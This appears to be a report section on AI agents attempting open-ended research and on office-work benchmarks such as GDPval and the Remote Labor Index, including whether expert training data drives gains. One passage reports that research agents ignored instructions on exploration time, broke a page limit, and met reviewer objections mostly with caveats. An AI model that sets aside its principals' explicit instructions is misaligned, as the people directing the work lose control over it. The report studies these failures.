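### Research without an answer key

AI research combines engineering, much of which a computer can check, with decisions about what to try and what the results mean. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on both by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables receives data unlike what it was built for.

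The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed broken computing environments, although nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests and settled for negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a direction after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

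Each agent could also ask another copy of the model to review its draft. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewer mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents treated both as about equally important.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide a training reward where results are hard to check, since the reviewers seemed better at judging research than the agents were at doing it. However, both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers would need to test whether the reviewers also recognise good papers, preferably ones too new for the model to have read.

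Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the failures, so they weren't limited to one model.

The agents were good at engineering but poor at judgement, as we would expect if the main problem were that judgement is hard to check. But that can't be the whole explanation, because both agents also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a program can easily check, and ignored instructions on how long to explore. A shortage of suitable data might explain more of these failures, since published papers rarely record how researchers spent their time or why they gave up on an idea. Recordings of researchers at work might teach agents to manage their time better, even if they didn't show which ideas worked.

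### Tests of office work

Office work has fewer tests that a computer can run, so the main benchmarks rely more on human judgment. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a human expert, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, including 3D design, architecture, video and web applications, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

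| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Grader | Professionals in the same field | Human evaluators |
| Score | Share of comparisons won or tied | Share of projects at least as good as a professional's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest best score against people | About 74% | 15.8% |

In the second benchmark's latest results, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed about 38 of the 240 projects to a professional standard, compared with six for the best system at launch. The press reported the new figure as 16.1%. It comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which runs the benchmark.

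A model's score can depend heavily on the test. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of its GDPval comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this figure in detail. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests roughly measure whether the work is as good as a professional's. The index's freelance projects are more often visual, use more specialised files, and fail as a whole if one important part is wrong.

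A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, comes from Mercor, the seller of expert data, and uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. It grades results against rubrics written by experts. Repeating this costs less than having a panel of experts grade the results each time, but a rubric can omit something important, as the one for the supply contract did.

Brand and Burnham, two researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed all three benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). They expect progress on the benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they don't think high scores would mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files.

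None of these scores measures reliability well either. A model that wins or ties 74% of comparisons loses the other 26%, and a loss could mean slightly clumsy slides or a ruinous budget mistake. The graders also judge the work before anyone has used it.

### Did expert data cause the gains?

The timing fits the view that more domain data makes AI more reliable. Douglas's neglect explanation implied that AI would improve faster at office work once laboratories paid for it, and this is roughly what happened. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, as spending on expert data grew.

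But almost everything else changed in the same months. Newer models had more computing power behind them and better training methods, and they worked longer. Artificial Analysis's *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used 30 to 60% more tokens than Opus 4.5 on the firm's version of GDPval. The latest models on the Remote Labor Index also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Some of the rise from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Fable 5 may therefore not come from what either model learned in training.

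If gains come from tasks with written criteria, they should be smaller where nobody can write good criteria. This more specific prediction might separate the explanations, but comparing the two benchmarks doesn't settle it, because which one improved faster depends on the scale. GDPval's best score rose by 26 percentage points, from 47.6% to 74%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole projects, rose by only 13, from 2.5% to 15.8%. Measured by the odds of success, the Remote Labor Index improved more, by a factor of about seven compared with about three for GDPval. The two benchmarks also didn't cover the same period or the same models.

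Comparing different qualities of the same work is more informative. In Artificial Analysis's (2026) test of long office tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the rubrics and on analytical quality, but lower on presentation. Analytical quality and presentation were both judged by comparing models' work instead of ticking off criteria, so only the presentation result seems to fit the prediction. That result may also have an unrelated cause, such as a change in how the model formats its answers. Together with METR's weak evidence of slower progress on maintainers' verdicts, these results suggest that gains may be smaller without a rubric but still occur.

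A model can be unreliable even when its results can be checked. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* contains 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, drawn from 55 branches of industry. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them. More domain data might raise that score, since laboratories may not yet have bought much for most of those branches, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what the laboratories have bought.

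Laboratories don't publish records of when they add training data for each field. Such records would help a great deal, even without new experiments. The company's developers adopted AI at different times, which helped He and colleagues estimate its effect by comparing adopters with developers who hadn't changed anything that month. Suppose a laboratory revealed that it had added 10,000 accounting tasks to its training in March and 10,000 legal tasks in September. If accounting scores jumped in spring and legal scores only in autumn, the added data would be a much more likely cause than general progress, which should affect both fields at once.

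### The comparison that would isolate data

An experiment with two copies of the same model would be better still. A laboratory would train the first copy on, say, 10,000 legal tasks and the second on 10,000 tasks of similar difficulty from other fields, using the same training method and amount of computing. If the second copy got no extra training, any advantage of the first might come from practice in general rather than from the legal tasks.

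Both copies would then do new legal work for real clients, with the same tools and time limit. Lawyers who had no part in writing the training tasks would judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. If the experts who wrote the rubrics also judged the test, the first copy might score better because it had learned their habits. Some of the contracts should contain a danger that the judges already know about from a later dispute, so that the test measures more than whether lawyers agree with one another.

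The experiment would need more cases than current benchmarks contain. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, detecting a rise in accepted projects from 16% to 20% would take about 1,400 projects for each copy, nearly six times the 240 in the Remote Labor Index. With only 240, the test could reliably detect only a rise of about ten percentage points. Having both copies attempt the same projects would somewhat reduce the number needed.

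The experiment would cost little by the industry's standards. Freelance projects in the index were worth $600 on average, so commissioning 1,400 at that price would cost about $840,000. Legal work and expert judges would cost more, but even several times that amount would be small beside the $34 million legal programme whose value the experiment would test.

Data buyers already run the simplest version of this experiment privately when they train a model with and without a supplier's batch of data. The closest published experiments are much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric training with imitation, but they used medical data for both, so their result shows the effect of the training method rather than the value of medical data. Yin and colleagues' comparison of mathematics with open-ended requests is closer, but they changed the source of the reward along with the prompts, and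 another AI model judged the answers.
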